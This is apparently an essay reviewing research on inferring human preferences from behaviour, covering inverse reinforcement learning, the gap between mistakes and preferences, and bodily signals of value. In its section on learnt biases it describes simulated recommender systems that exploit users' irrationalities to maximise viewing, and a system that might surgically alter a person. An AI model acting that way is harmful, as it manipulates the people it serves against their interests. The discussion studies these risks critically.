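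All this assumes that researchers know what people are comparing when they choose. Knox and colleagues studied choices between two short clips of behaviour. The designers of most earlier systems had assumed that people compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total, because only the second car has lost anything so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how far each clip departs from the best available decisions, and this assumption predicted real people's answers better in a simple simulated world. They also proved that with unlimited answers of this kind, a program can find a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. Answers based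 on total reward don't guarantee this, because in some settings they leave out information the program needs.

### Beliefs and preferences

People's choices depend on both their beliefs about what will happen and their preferences. Suppose two people are considering a training course. The first thinks it gives her a 50% chance of a job worth 100 to her. The second thinks it gives her a 10% chance of a job worth 500 to her. The expected value is 50 for both, so both will pay any price below 50 and refuse any price above it.

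If a careers adviser convinces both that their chance of getting the job is 50%, the first will still pay no more than 50, while the second will pay up to 250. A system designed to help them has to tell them apart, for instance to decide whether it is worth finding the second woman another way into the job.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The researcher then estimates the probabilities from what happened and attributes everything else to preference. If the true chance is 50%, this gives the right answer for the first person but gives 100 instead of 500 for the second, and nothing in her choices would reveal the error. The assumption is much less plausible for a patient choosing a treatment for the first time than for a commuter who has caught the same bus four hundred times. Rawat and Rust point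 out that methods that avoid modelling the world explicitly still make this assumption, because they use recorded outcomes in place of what people expected.

When researchers already know the reward, they can infer people's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that servers want only to win the game. They could then use the direction of the serves to infer how likely the players thought each serve was to win, and they attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. The scoring in tennis makes the goal clear, but for most of what people do, both the goal and the beliefs are unknown.

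Patience is a third unknown. Someone who doesn't save for a pension may care little about comfort in old age, may expect to die young, or may discount the future heavily. Researchers often assume a discount factor, and estimating one instead requires further assumptions about rewards.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Even if the person is perfectly rational and the observer knows her beliefs and discount factor, many reward functions fit her choices. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but her policy provides only 20 independent probabilities, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one.

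*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions one alternative, a reward function that gives every action in every state the same number. A person with that reward has no reason to prefer anything, so whatever she does is optimal. Softmax choice rules this out in simple cases, because such a person would walk and take the bus equally often. Another alternative multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This leaves the best action unchanged, and for a softmax chooser, dividing β by that number exactly offsets the change. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves choices unchanged, as long as every course of action lasts equally long.

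Potential shaping is harder to spot. Give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the canal bridge on the commuter's route has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0, and each move's reward is increased by the change in potential. She now earns 5 extra for reaching the bridge and loses 5 for leaving it. Ignoring discounting, every route to the office has the same total reward as before, so she makes the same choices. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding rewards in this way never alters the best policy. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further knowledge of the environment. A program could therefore conclude that she loves arriving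 at the bridge and hates leaving it, and her choice of route would never provide evidence against this.

This does no harm if the system only has to pick a route for her, even if the city changes, because potential shaping preserves the best policies whatever the actions lead to, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains. It can do harm when the reward function can depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads, as in most of the methods above. The program then has to store the average of the potential over the possible results, and that average still uses the old probabilities after the city changes.

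Suppose another commuter gets a reward of 4 from taking the bus and 3 from walking, and doesn't care whether he is late. The bus is on time half the time, and walking always gets him there on time. We can build a false reward function by giving arriving on time a potential of 10 and everything else 0. It assigns 4 + 5 = 9 to taking the bus and 3 + 10 = 13 to walking, and subtracts 10 from the reward for the first thing he does after arriving on time. The average totals are still 9 − 5 = 4 for the bus and 13 − 10 = 3 for walking, so both reward functions imply that he prefers the bus. Then the city builds a bus lane and the bus is always on time. His true rewards don't change, but the false reward function still assigns 9 to taking the bus and now always subtracts 10 afterwards. The bus comes to −1 and walking to 3, so the program predicts that a more reliable bus will make him walk.

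Rawat and Rust give an extreme case of the same problem. If a person is modelled as a softmax chooser with β = 1, a program can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. This reward function fits the record perfectly but contains no information about why she acts. An inferred reward function can therefore just restate the policy, in which case it will fail as a copied policy does if the city covers the canal path.

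Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) saw this failure in a simulated four-legged robot. One method learnt a reward that mixed preferences with the robot's original dynamics, and that reward was useless after the researchers disabled two of the legs. A method that separated the two let the robot learn a new way to crawl. The second method is guaranteed to work only if each action always has the same result in a given state and rewards depend only on the state, and few human decisions meet either condition.

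### Watching people in varied environments

The bus lane also suggests a remedy. Before it opened, the true and false reward functions predicted the same behaviour, but afterwards one predicted that the commuter would keep taking the bus and the other that he would walk. An observer who watched him in both periods could reject the false one.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* shows that if an experimenter can put a person in any environment, a few environments are enough to remove all the ambiguity about the person's reward function that experiments can remove. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, proves that for softmax choosers, two environments that differ in the right way are typically enough to identify the reward function up to an added constant. Watching two people who share a reward function but differ in patience can have the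 same effect. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two or three such observations suffice.

These theorems assume unlimited data. If the bus lane had raised punctuality only from 50% to 52%, the true reward function would imply that the commuter takes the bus on 73% of mornings (with β = 1), and the false one would imply 69%. An observer would need hundreds of mornings to tell these apart. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result that, with finite data, the error depends on how different the environments are.

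The theorems also assume that the person wants the same things in both environments. That is reasonable for a commuter and a bus lane. Moving to another country or having a child changes a person's circumstances far more, which should make the inference more precise, but such changes are also the most likely to alter what the person wants.

Without such variation, researchers have to add an assumption, commonly that they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction. The researchers set the reward for quitting at zero, measured every other reward against it, and used the inferred preferences to work out which episodes a publisher should charge for. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can fit every recorded choice and still give wrong predictions about new circumstances.

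Such predictions have been more accurate than these difficulties might suggest. Rawat and Rust report that models estimated on the control group of a field experiment, whose circumstances the experimenters did not change, have accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. Some predictions are also the same under every reward function that fits the observed choices. How serious the ambiguity is therefore depends on how much the new situation differs from the old ones and on which question the system has to answer.

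### Route choice, where the method works

The largest published success of inverse reinforcement learning is in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Matt Barnes and colleagues inferred drivers' and riders' preferences from 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application as of August 2026. The states were about 200 million stretches of road and the actions were turns. The program's inputs for each stretch included its predicted travel time, distance, speed limit and surface.

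*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) measures route quality as the share of trips in which the traveller took exactly the suggested route. The baseline system chose the fastest route after applying hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The inferred reward function, which has 360 million parameters, improved route quality over this baseline by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as scooters. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to 50%.

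So the figures measure how well the system predicts routes, and they don't directly show that anyone had a better journey. Barnes says that live experiments with users brought improvements, but gives no numbers. The data is also partly circular, because Google collected the trips while people were using the app's navigation, and some of them presumably took a road because Google Maps told them to.

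In nine test cities, the hand-tuned system matched 43% of driving routes. A neural network that used only general properties of roads raised this to 46%. Giving each stretch of road its own adjustable number instead raised it to 49%, and combining the two gave 50%. Most of the improvement came from learning about particular roads rather than what drivers like in roads generally.

Both accounts give the same example of such local learning. A road in Nottingham has a gate, so Google's data listed it as private and the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, because the gate is almost never shut. The program gave that stretch a large positive reward, which corrected the route but treated the drivers' knowledge that the map was wrong as a preference for that piece of road. The reward will remain even if the owner starts shutting the gate.

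In routing, an error like this delays a traveller by a few minutes, and new trips will correct it. Route choice suits the method in other ways too. The traveller states the goal by typing in a destination, and the map lists nearly all the options. Travel times are short and familiar, so it is reasonable to assume that people's beliefs are about right. Every new destination is a slightly different decision problem with the same underlying preferences, which is close to the varied environments that the theorems require. This variety is also why Barnes and colleagues inferred a reward function instead of copying routes, since a reward for each road can be used for trips to any destination.

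### Decisions that people make once

A woman who turns down a job abroad and stays near her sick father may never face the same choice again. Maximum likelihood estimation can't give a usable estimate from this single observation, because the value of β·(u(A) − u(B)) that makes her choice most probable is infinite. A program can only get a sensible answer by adding assumptions or by pooling her choice with other people's.

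Pooling people's choices again raises the question of whose preferences are being inferred. If 80% of a thousand people in her position stay, the softmax formula again gives 1.39. That would be correct if all of them leaned mildly towards staying. But the figure would also be 80% if 800 people were certain they should stay and 200 were certain they should go, and the average would then describe none of them. Repeated choices by the same person would distinguish these cases, but there are no repeated choices for a decision like this.

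Her beliefs are also much harder to guess than a driver's. She may have stayed because she thought her father had a year to live, or because she doubted that the job would last. The record may contain his prognosis, but not how she interpreted it. It is unlikely to list her other options, such as asking the employer to wait. The consequences spread over decades, so an error in the assumed discount factor greatly changes the inferred preferences. Sen's objection matters most here, because she may have stayed out of duty while wishing she could go. A system that interpreted her choice as simply a preference for living at home would give her bad advice after her father died.

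Some researchers try to infer named values instead of a single reward. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of values that matter in some setting. Their method learns what counts as serving each value, then how heavily each person weighs them. This is closer to what the proposal needs, because a system could in principle learn that the woman gives great weight to family and apply this to other decisions. So far they have tested it only on simulated firefighters and simulated route choice. Even in the simulated road network, correlations between the values made the weights hard to learn. If the safest road is usually also the quickest, a driver's routes reveal little about whether she cares about safety or speed. A decision about a job or a parent involves far more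 correlated considerations.

More computing power won't fix this. Rawat and Rust describe great progress on large problems, but they conclude that nobody can recover a unique set of rewards and beliefs from behaviour without strong prior assumptions, which are hard to check. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that getting people's motives wrong matters little if a system only has to imitate them, but makes it fail if it has to find out what they want. Such a system also needs a correct account of how preferences turn into behaviour, and nearly all the methods above assume that people choose the best option apart from random noise.

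## Telling mistakes from preferences

A smoker tells her sister that she wants to quit and throws her cigarettes away every Sunday night, but on 90% of Monday mornings she buys another packet. If we assume that people choose the best option apart from random noise, the softmax formula gives a utility difference of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in favour of smoking, and the Mondays when she holds out count as noise. Most people would say instead that she wants to quit and keeps failing. The argument's third premise is that a system trained on the record can also tell this kind of failure from a preference.

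Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make the most general objection to the premise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They argue that no amount of observation can separate a person's mistakes from her preferences without assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which covers everything that turns the reward function into behaviour, including her biases, her forgetfulness and the limits of her foresight. Mathematically, a planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy:

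p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both p and R from it. This is a bit like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say which numbers they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and how the world responds to each action, so further observation can't help. If people are rational, watching them in varied environments reduces the ambiguity about their preferences, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the ambiguity between mistakes and preferences.

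Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The smoker's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting to quit, wanting to smoke, or wanting something unrelated to either.

### Playing safe

If every reward function is still possible, a system might at least look for a course of action that can't go too badly wrong. Write V(π, R) for the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect when R is the true reward function, and V*(R) for the most that any policy could collect. The regret of a policy is the difference:

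Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017). Whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

The reason is that the best policy under a reward function R is the worst under its negative, −R. A policy's regrets under the two therefore add up to the gap between the best and the worst outcome, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. Suppose quitting is worth 1 to the smoker and carrying on is worth −1, or the other way round. A system that makes her quit risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is 1 in either case, which is the lowest it can guarantee.

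This bound covers the worst case over all reward functions, including implausible ones. A system that could dismiss those would do much better, and an obvious way to do so is to prefer simple explanations.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually choose among the curves using Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. They then construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that are very simple and fit the policy perfectly but are useless. For the smoker, the three pairs are as follows.

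| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her | What a system serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing | Anything, since nothing can help or harm her |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake, on Sundays or on Mondays | Help her go on exactly as she does now |
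| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake | Stop her buying cigarettes, but also stop her eating breakfast and talking to her sister |

Any pair that fits her behaviour contains all the information in the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be.

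A fourth pair would do more harm. Most people would accept the explanation that she wants to be healthy but gives in to cravings on Mondays. The fourth pair reverses the sign of every reward in that explanation, and its planner reverses the sign again before doing anything else. The two reversals cancel, so her behaviour is the same, and the program is only a few characters longer. On this reading, she wants to ruin her health but plans badly most of the time, and she succeeds on Mondays. A system that accepted this explanation would work against everything she cares about, and a preference for simpler explanations would give it almost no reason to choose the original.

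Opposite goals can also produce the same behaviour in less contrived cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants to win his money and judges from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Most of us could find out which is right by watching Alice on other evenings, but we would be relying on many assumptions we already hold about people. The calculation in her brain might also reveal her goal, if anyone could tell what each part of it represented.

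### What is proved and what is conjecture

The theorem that any reward function fits any policy is fully proven, but the results about simplicity depend on the choice of programming language. One could design a language in which the single character 0 encodes the sensible explanation of the smoker and every other explanation takes a billion characters. Switching from one language to another changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two languages.

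Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. For these languages they prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit, and that the sign-flipped pair is about as simple as the original. They argue, but do not prove, that ordinary languages are reasonable in this sense. That claim is hard to doubt, because the operations take a line or two in any familiar language.

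They also conjecture, on informal evidence, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people in one study disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Any way of dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes therefore contains extra information about whoever made the division. Philosophers have looked for a simple way to make this division for thousands of years without finding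 one that others accept.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on this conjecture. If the shortest program for human behaviour did run a realistic planner on realistic goals, the sensible explanation would be only as simple as the degenerate ones and its own sign-flipped version, so simplicity still wouldn't single it out. Pooling data from many people doesn't help either, because the same few lines of code turn the shortest description of a million people into a million degenerate pairs.

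Armstrong and Mindermann consider other repairs. They sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but they expect other bad pairs to pass, such as those that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

### Where people get their assumptions

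The smoker's sister can easily tell that the smoker wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements all the time and often agree on them. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, they conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and compare their result to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

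*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of assumptions that help tell mistakes from preferences. One is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Programmers may build in such assumptions without noticing when they correct "obvious" errors in their data. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

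But the record already contains many of these assumptions. Novels, advice columns and court judgments are full of people calling other people's choices mistakes, and a language model that has learnt from them can predict that most readers would call the smoker's Monday purchase a lapse. The theorem still holds, because somebody has to decide that the system should treat such judgements as evidence about mistakes, and not just as more behaviour to predict. That one assumption replaces a very long list, though, and it seems reasonable where people agree. It is less useful where they disagree or all overlook the same mistake. Psychologists identified many biases only recently, so most older writing won't label them as biases. People's reports about their own values also need care, since even the order of the questions can change their answers.

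Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of that person's policy. He thinks this problem remains wide open.

Christiano's main point is that a system meant to do better than human experts has to discard some of what they do, and its model of mistakes determines what it discards. Modelling the experts more accurately doesn't help in choosing a model of mistakes, because a perfectly accurate model of an expert keeps the mistakes too. Christiano doubts that describing human imperfections would be any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole. He also suspects that cognitive science will show that the question was badly defined. If the brain is optimising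 anything in a principled sense, it is probably reproductive success, which isn't the answer anybody wants.

He does think simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. The normative assumption is that departures from the best route are random slips. Most drivers would agree, since people rarely miss a turning on purpose. He doesn't expect the same assumption to work for designing a city or running a company.

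A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests that when a preference is unclear, a system should protect the person's agency, even if that means satisfying her other preferences less well. This is a sensible precaution, but it is another normative assumption. It also gives no clear answer for the smoker, because hiding her cigarettes takes a decision away from her, but she might say the craving had already taken it away.

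### Modelling known biases

One reply to the impossibility result is to give up on fully general planners and model the mistakes that psychologists have already identified. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) takes this approach. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe this line of work, the program allows for specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards, and infers them together with the person's preferences. Such a model explains why the smoker prefers quitting when the next cigarette is hours away but prefers the cigarette when she is standing in the shop. A model that allows only random noise fails here because her mistakes are all in the same direction.

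The normative assumption is that the list of biases is complete, so everything else she does reflects what she wants. This approach is reasonable for a well-studied bias that the person herself would call a mistake. But *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, an early forum essay on the problem, argues that a system would include any bias missing from the list in the values it infers, and might never remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann put the number of known biases in the hundreds.

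Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to limited foresight in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They studied 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars in a driving game. Standard methods assume that people take the whole future into account. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies on one shared reward function, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps, and learnt which mixture best fitted each situation. The model's top prediction matched what people did 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, against 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% against 62.9% in the driving game. The inferred depth of planning also correlated with people's self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

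This is good evidence that foresight varies from moment to moment, but weaker evidence that the method finds what people want. Kim and colleagues report that their inferred reward function was consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement seems to come from the better planner. They assume that short foresight limits how well people pursue a goal and is not part of the goal. That is hardly controversial for someone trying to cross a road within thirty seconds, but it would be less safe to assume about someone who lives for the moment on principle.

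### Learning the planner from known goals

*Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* also proposes learning the biases instead of listing them. Researchers would pay a representative sample of people to carry out tasks with simple, known goals, and record everything they did. Because the goals are known, the system would only have to infer the planner, which it could then use to infer people's goals elsewhere. The sign-flipped explanation fails within these tasks, because a person with a reversed planner would not head for the exit of a maze when paid to get out. The author worries about the amount of data needed, since a complete model of human planning might require as much information as a brain contains, which the author estimates at tens of petabytes.

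In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tested how well a program can learn a planner. They represented the planner as a differentiable program, meaning that training can gradually adjust its internal numbers to fit the behaviour. Learning the planner sometimes gave better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates exact planning, and the approximation lost far more accuracy than the learning gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine flexible learning with knowledge of human biases. The loss of accuracy was partly due to engineering, and better networks may have reduced it since 2019.

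The normative assumptions are harder to improve. One is that participants want what the instructions tell them to want, which is plausible if the pay is good. Another is that people plan for their own goals as they plan for assigned ones, which is much more doubtful, because an hour of solving mazes doesn't bring on a craving for nicotine or the fear of losing a parent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a planner is a function defined on every possible reward function, so observing its output for a hundred of them doesn't determine its output for the rest.

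Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar method that starts from a softmax planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who is systematically irrational. They call it a promising first try. The method adds the assumption that people are fairly close to rational, which at least rules out the idea that the smoker is trying to ruin her health and mostly failing. It is unclear whether this assumption is accurate enough to identify her actual lapses.

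### People whose preferences reverse

Even a correct model of a bias may not be enough to tell mistakes from preferences. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who discount the future hyperbolically. Most methods assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies it by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and many experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

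Skalse and Abate give the example of joining a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home gives 0. Each comes one step after the last, and k is 1. Before she joins, a woman values the whole plan at

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so joining and exercising looks better than going home. Once she has the membership, exercising comes to

−16 + 30/2 = −1

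and now she would rather go home. Her reward function hasn't changed. Only exponential discounting avoids such reversals in every case.

The same reward function and discounting can lead to three kinds of behaviour. A resolute person joins a gym and exercises as planned. A naïve person joins, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each kind of behaviour and ask how much an observer can learn from the resulting choices, even with unlimited data.

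Their answer is discouraging. Suppose the observer knows exactly how the woman discounts and which kind of planner she is, and wants to work out what would be best for her under steady, exponential discounting. In nearly every environment with a definite end, her choices fit reward functions that give different answers about what would be best. The only exceptions are cases where the two kinds of discounting agree about the first step into the future.

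In the gym example, the naïve woman's behaviour also fits a reward function that gives 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. When she makes each choice, joining is still worth 1 and exercising −1, so she would behave in exactly the same way. Removing the discounting shows what is best for her in the long run. Under the original reward function, joining and exercising gives −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so she should go to the gym. Under the alternative, it gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while joining and going home gives 1, so she should join but never exercise. The theorem concerns one environment at a time, so observing her in another, where the benefits of exercise came sooner, could presumably distinguish the two explanations.

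A normative assumption also has to specify which of a person's conflicting preferences counts. The usual choice is the patient preference, formed in advance. That is reasonable for the smoker who throws away her cigarettes to make it harder to smoke on Monday. It is less clearly right for a man who decides on Monday to work all weekend and then takes his daughter to the beach on Saturday, because his decision on Monday may have been the mistake. Skalse and Abate observe that once preferences change over time, there is no longer one clear sense in which one policy is better than another, and they don't say which preference should count.

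### People who are still learning

People also make poor choices because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. In the paper's model, she has a fixed reward function but doesn't know it at the start. She learns about it from the reward she gets after each choice, while the system sees only the choices.

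What the system can infer depends on how she learns. Suppose first that we know only that her average shortfall per choice, compared with the best available option, shrinks towards zero. The system can then find her favourite option by guessing whatever she chose last time. The total shortfall from these guesses is at most 1 more than the bound on hers. But the system may not be able to learn the rest of her preferences. If she only ever watches thrillers, she may love thrillers and hate comedies, or she may like all films equally.

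The system can do better if she makes softmax choices based on her current estimates, and these estimates approach the truth. She then keeps choosing her second and third favourites now and again, and the system can infer from the frequencies how much she likes each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the system can recover her whole reward function, apart from an added constant, if it knows the softmax parameter β. When she learns at a typical rate, observing a hundred times as many choices cuts the system's average error roughly tenfold.

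Both versions treat early choices as mistakes and later ones as evidence of what she wanted all along. This is sensible for films but backwards for cigarettes, because many people dislike their first cigarette and later buy them without hesitation. A method that relies on later choices would imply that the smoker had gradually discovered how much she likes smoking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues themselves acknowledge that softmax choice neglects the limits of human reasoning, since a perfect softmax chooser would need to know exactly what each option is worth.

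### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Every one of these replies uses a simplified model of people, and Skalse and Abate think that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be entirely correct. In their 2024 paper, they therefore ask whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. The problem is manageable if it does, but may be insurmountable in practice if small errors in the model lead to large errors in the preferences.

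Small errors in the assumed discount factor can greatly distort inferred values when consequences are distant. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 1 unit of pleasure now and causes harm in 30 years, and her choices show that she is indifferent between smoking and not smoking. The discounted harm must then equal 1 unit. If her yearly discount factor is 0.95, the undiscounted harm is 1/0.95³⁰ ≈ 4.7. If it is 0.90, the harm is about 23.6. A difference of 0.05 in the assumed discount factor therefore changes the inferred importance of her health about fivefold. The shape of the discount curve also matters. If she discounts hyperbolically, but treats the first year the same as in the 0.95 case, the inferred harm is only about 2.6.

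Experiments support this. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) built many models from behavioural psychology into inverse reinforcement learning, and found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied observers who are mistaken about which options a person had, and found that this mistake had catastrophic results in some cases. Such an observer might conclude that the smoker prefers cigarettes to nicotine gum, not knowing that the shop had run out of gum.

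Irrationality can even help an observer who models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021), a person has to move near a dangerous hole, with two possible rewards beyond it. A rational person backs away whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers, so an observer who knows she is optimistic learns which one that is. An observer who takes her for a careful planner might conclude that she wants it enough to justify the risk.

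### The danger of learning people's biases

A system that models people's mistakes also learns how to cause them. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the risk with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Five numbers describe how a video matches a user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and another five describe how well it exploits the user's irrationalities, for instance with cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

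exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. A close match of either kind keeps people watching. But the user gains only from a match with her preferences, and her reward for watching is 10 − 100·Δ_R². Zero stands for what she would have got from doing something else.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A service that had complete information about its users and chose videos to maximise completions got them to finish about 77% of its videos. It gave them a reward of about −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else. A service with the same information that chose the video each user would most enjoy got users to finish only about 46%, but gave them a reward of about +3. Among the services that maximised completions, the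 one that started with information only about users' irrationalities did the most harm at first. The one that started with information only about their preferences did the least, but became more harmful as it learnt their irrationalities.

The simulation doesn't show how large such effects are in real life, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the point at which watching becomes worse than doing something else and assumed that tricks give users nothing. But the mechanism is plausible. A company that knows only what people want has to offer them some of it to keep their attention, while one that knows their weaknesses can keep it without giving them anything. Gorman and Armstrong also cite a field experiment in which some people clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system trained to maximise clicks would make their search harder.

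Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn people's values directly, before it learns much about their biases or behaviour. Training on the record more or less reverses this order. A system trained to predict people from the record learns a great deal about their behaviour before anyone supplies the normative assumptions needed to infer their values. If it then infers values by modelling biases, it learns the biases in the process.

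A system that has correctly inferred someone's goals can still be dangerous. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can change a person's behaviour by means ranging from an advertisement to brain surgery. If she pursues her goals imperfectly, a system that maximises her reward function does better by making her pursue them perfectly than by leaving her as she is. For the smoker, this could mean a reminder on Monday morning or an operation that removes the craving along with much else. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. A complete reward function would presumably count the operation as a loss if she cares about making her own decisions, but her cigarette purchases provide almost no evidence of how much she cares about that.

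## What bodily and brain signals say about value

The smoker's purchases fit a wish to smoke and a wish to quit equally well, so it is natural to look to her body for evidence of what she values. When she buys her packet on Monday morning, her pulse probably quickens, and a scanner would show activity in parts of her brain that respond to rewards. The argument's fourth premise is that signals like these provide the information about values that choices leave out.

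People interpret bodily signals in at least three ways. A fast pulse can be evidence of a feeling, such as dread. Activity in a brain region can be part of the process of choosing. A fever can look like the body pursuing a goal of its own, whatever the person feels or chooses. A system that uses a signal to measure value has to adopt one of these interpretations, and its recommendations will often depend on which one it adopts.

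### Evidence of a feeling

Psychologists often place feelings on two scales. Arousal runs from drowsy to frantic, and valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Terror and delight are both high in arousal but have opposite valence.

Heart rate and sweating mostly track arousal, but valence, meaning whether a feeling is good or bad, would be more useful for identifying values. A pulse of 120 could come from a first kiss, a near miss on the motorway or a flight of stairs. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel and colleagues (2018) pooled 202 studies that provoked emotions in the laboratory and measured bodily responses. Emotions such as anger and fear did change people's bodies, but the changes varied so much within each emotion that none had a reliable pattern of its own.

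*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions and found that smiles and scowls are much more loosely linked to how people feel than most people assume. Angry people scowl only about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. Suppose a man is angry 5% of the time, and scowls in 30% of his angry moments and 5% of the others. Then only 24% of his scowls come from anger, and a system that treated every scowl as disapproval would be wrong about three times in four.

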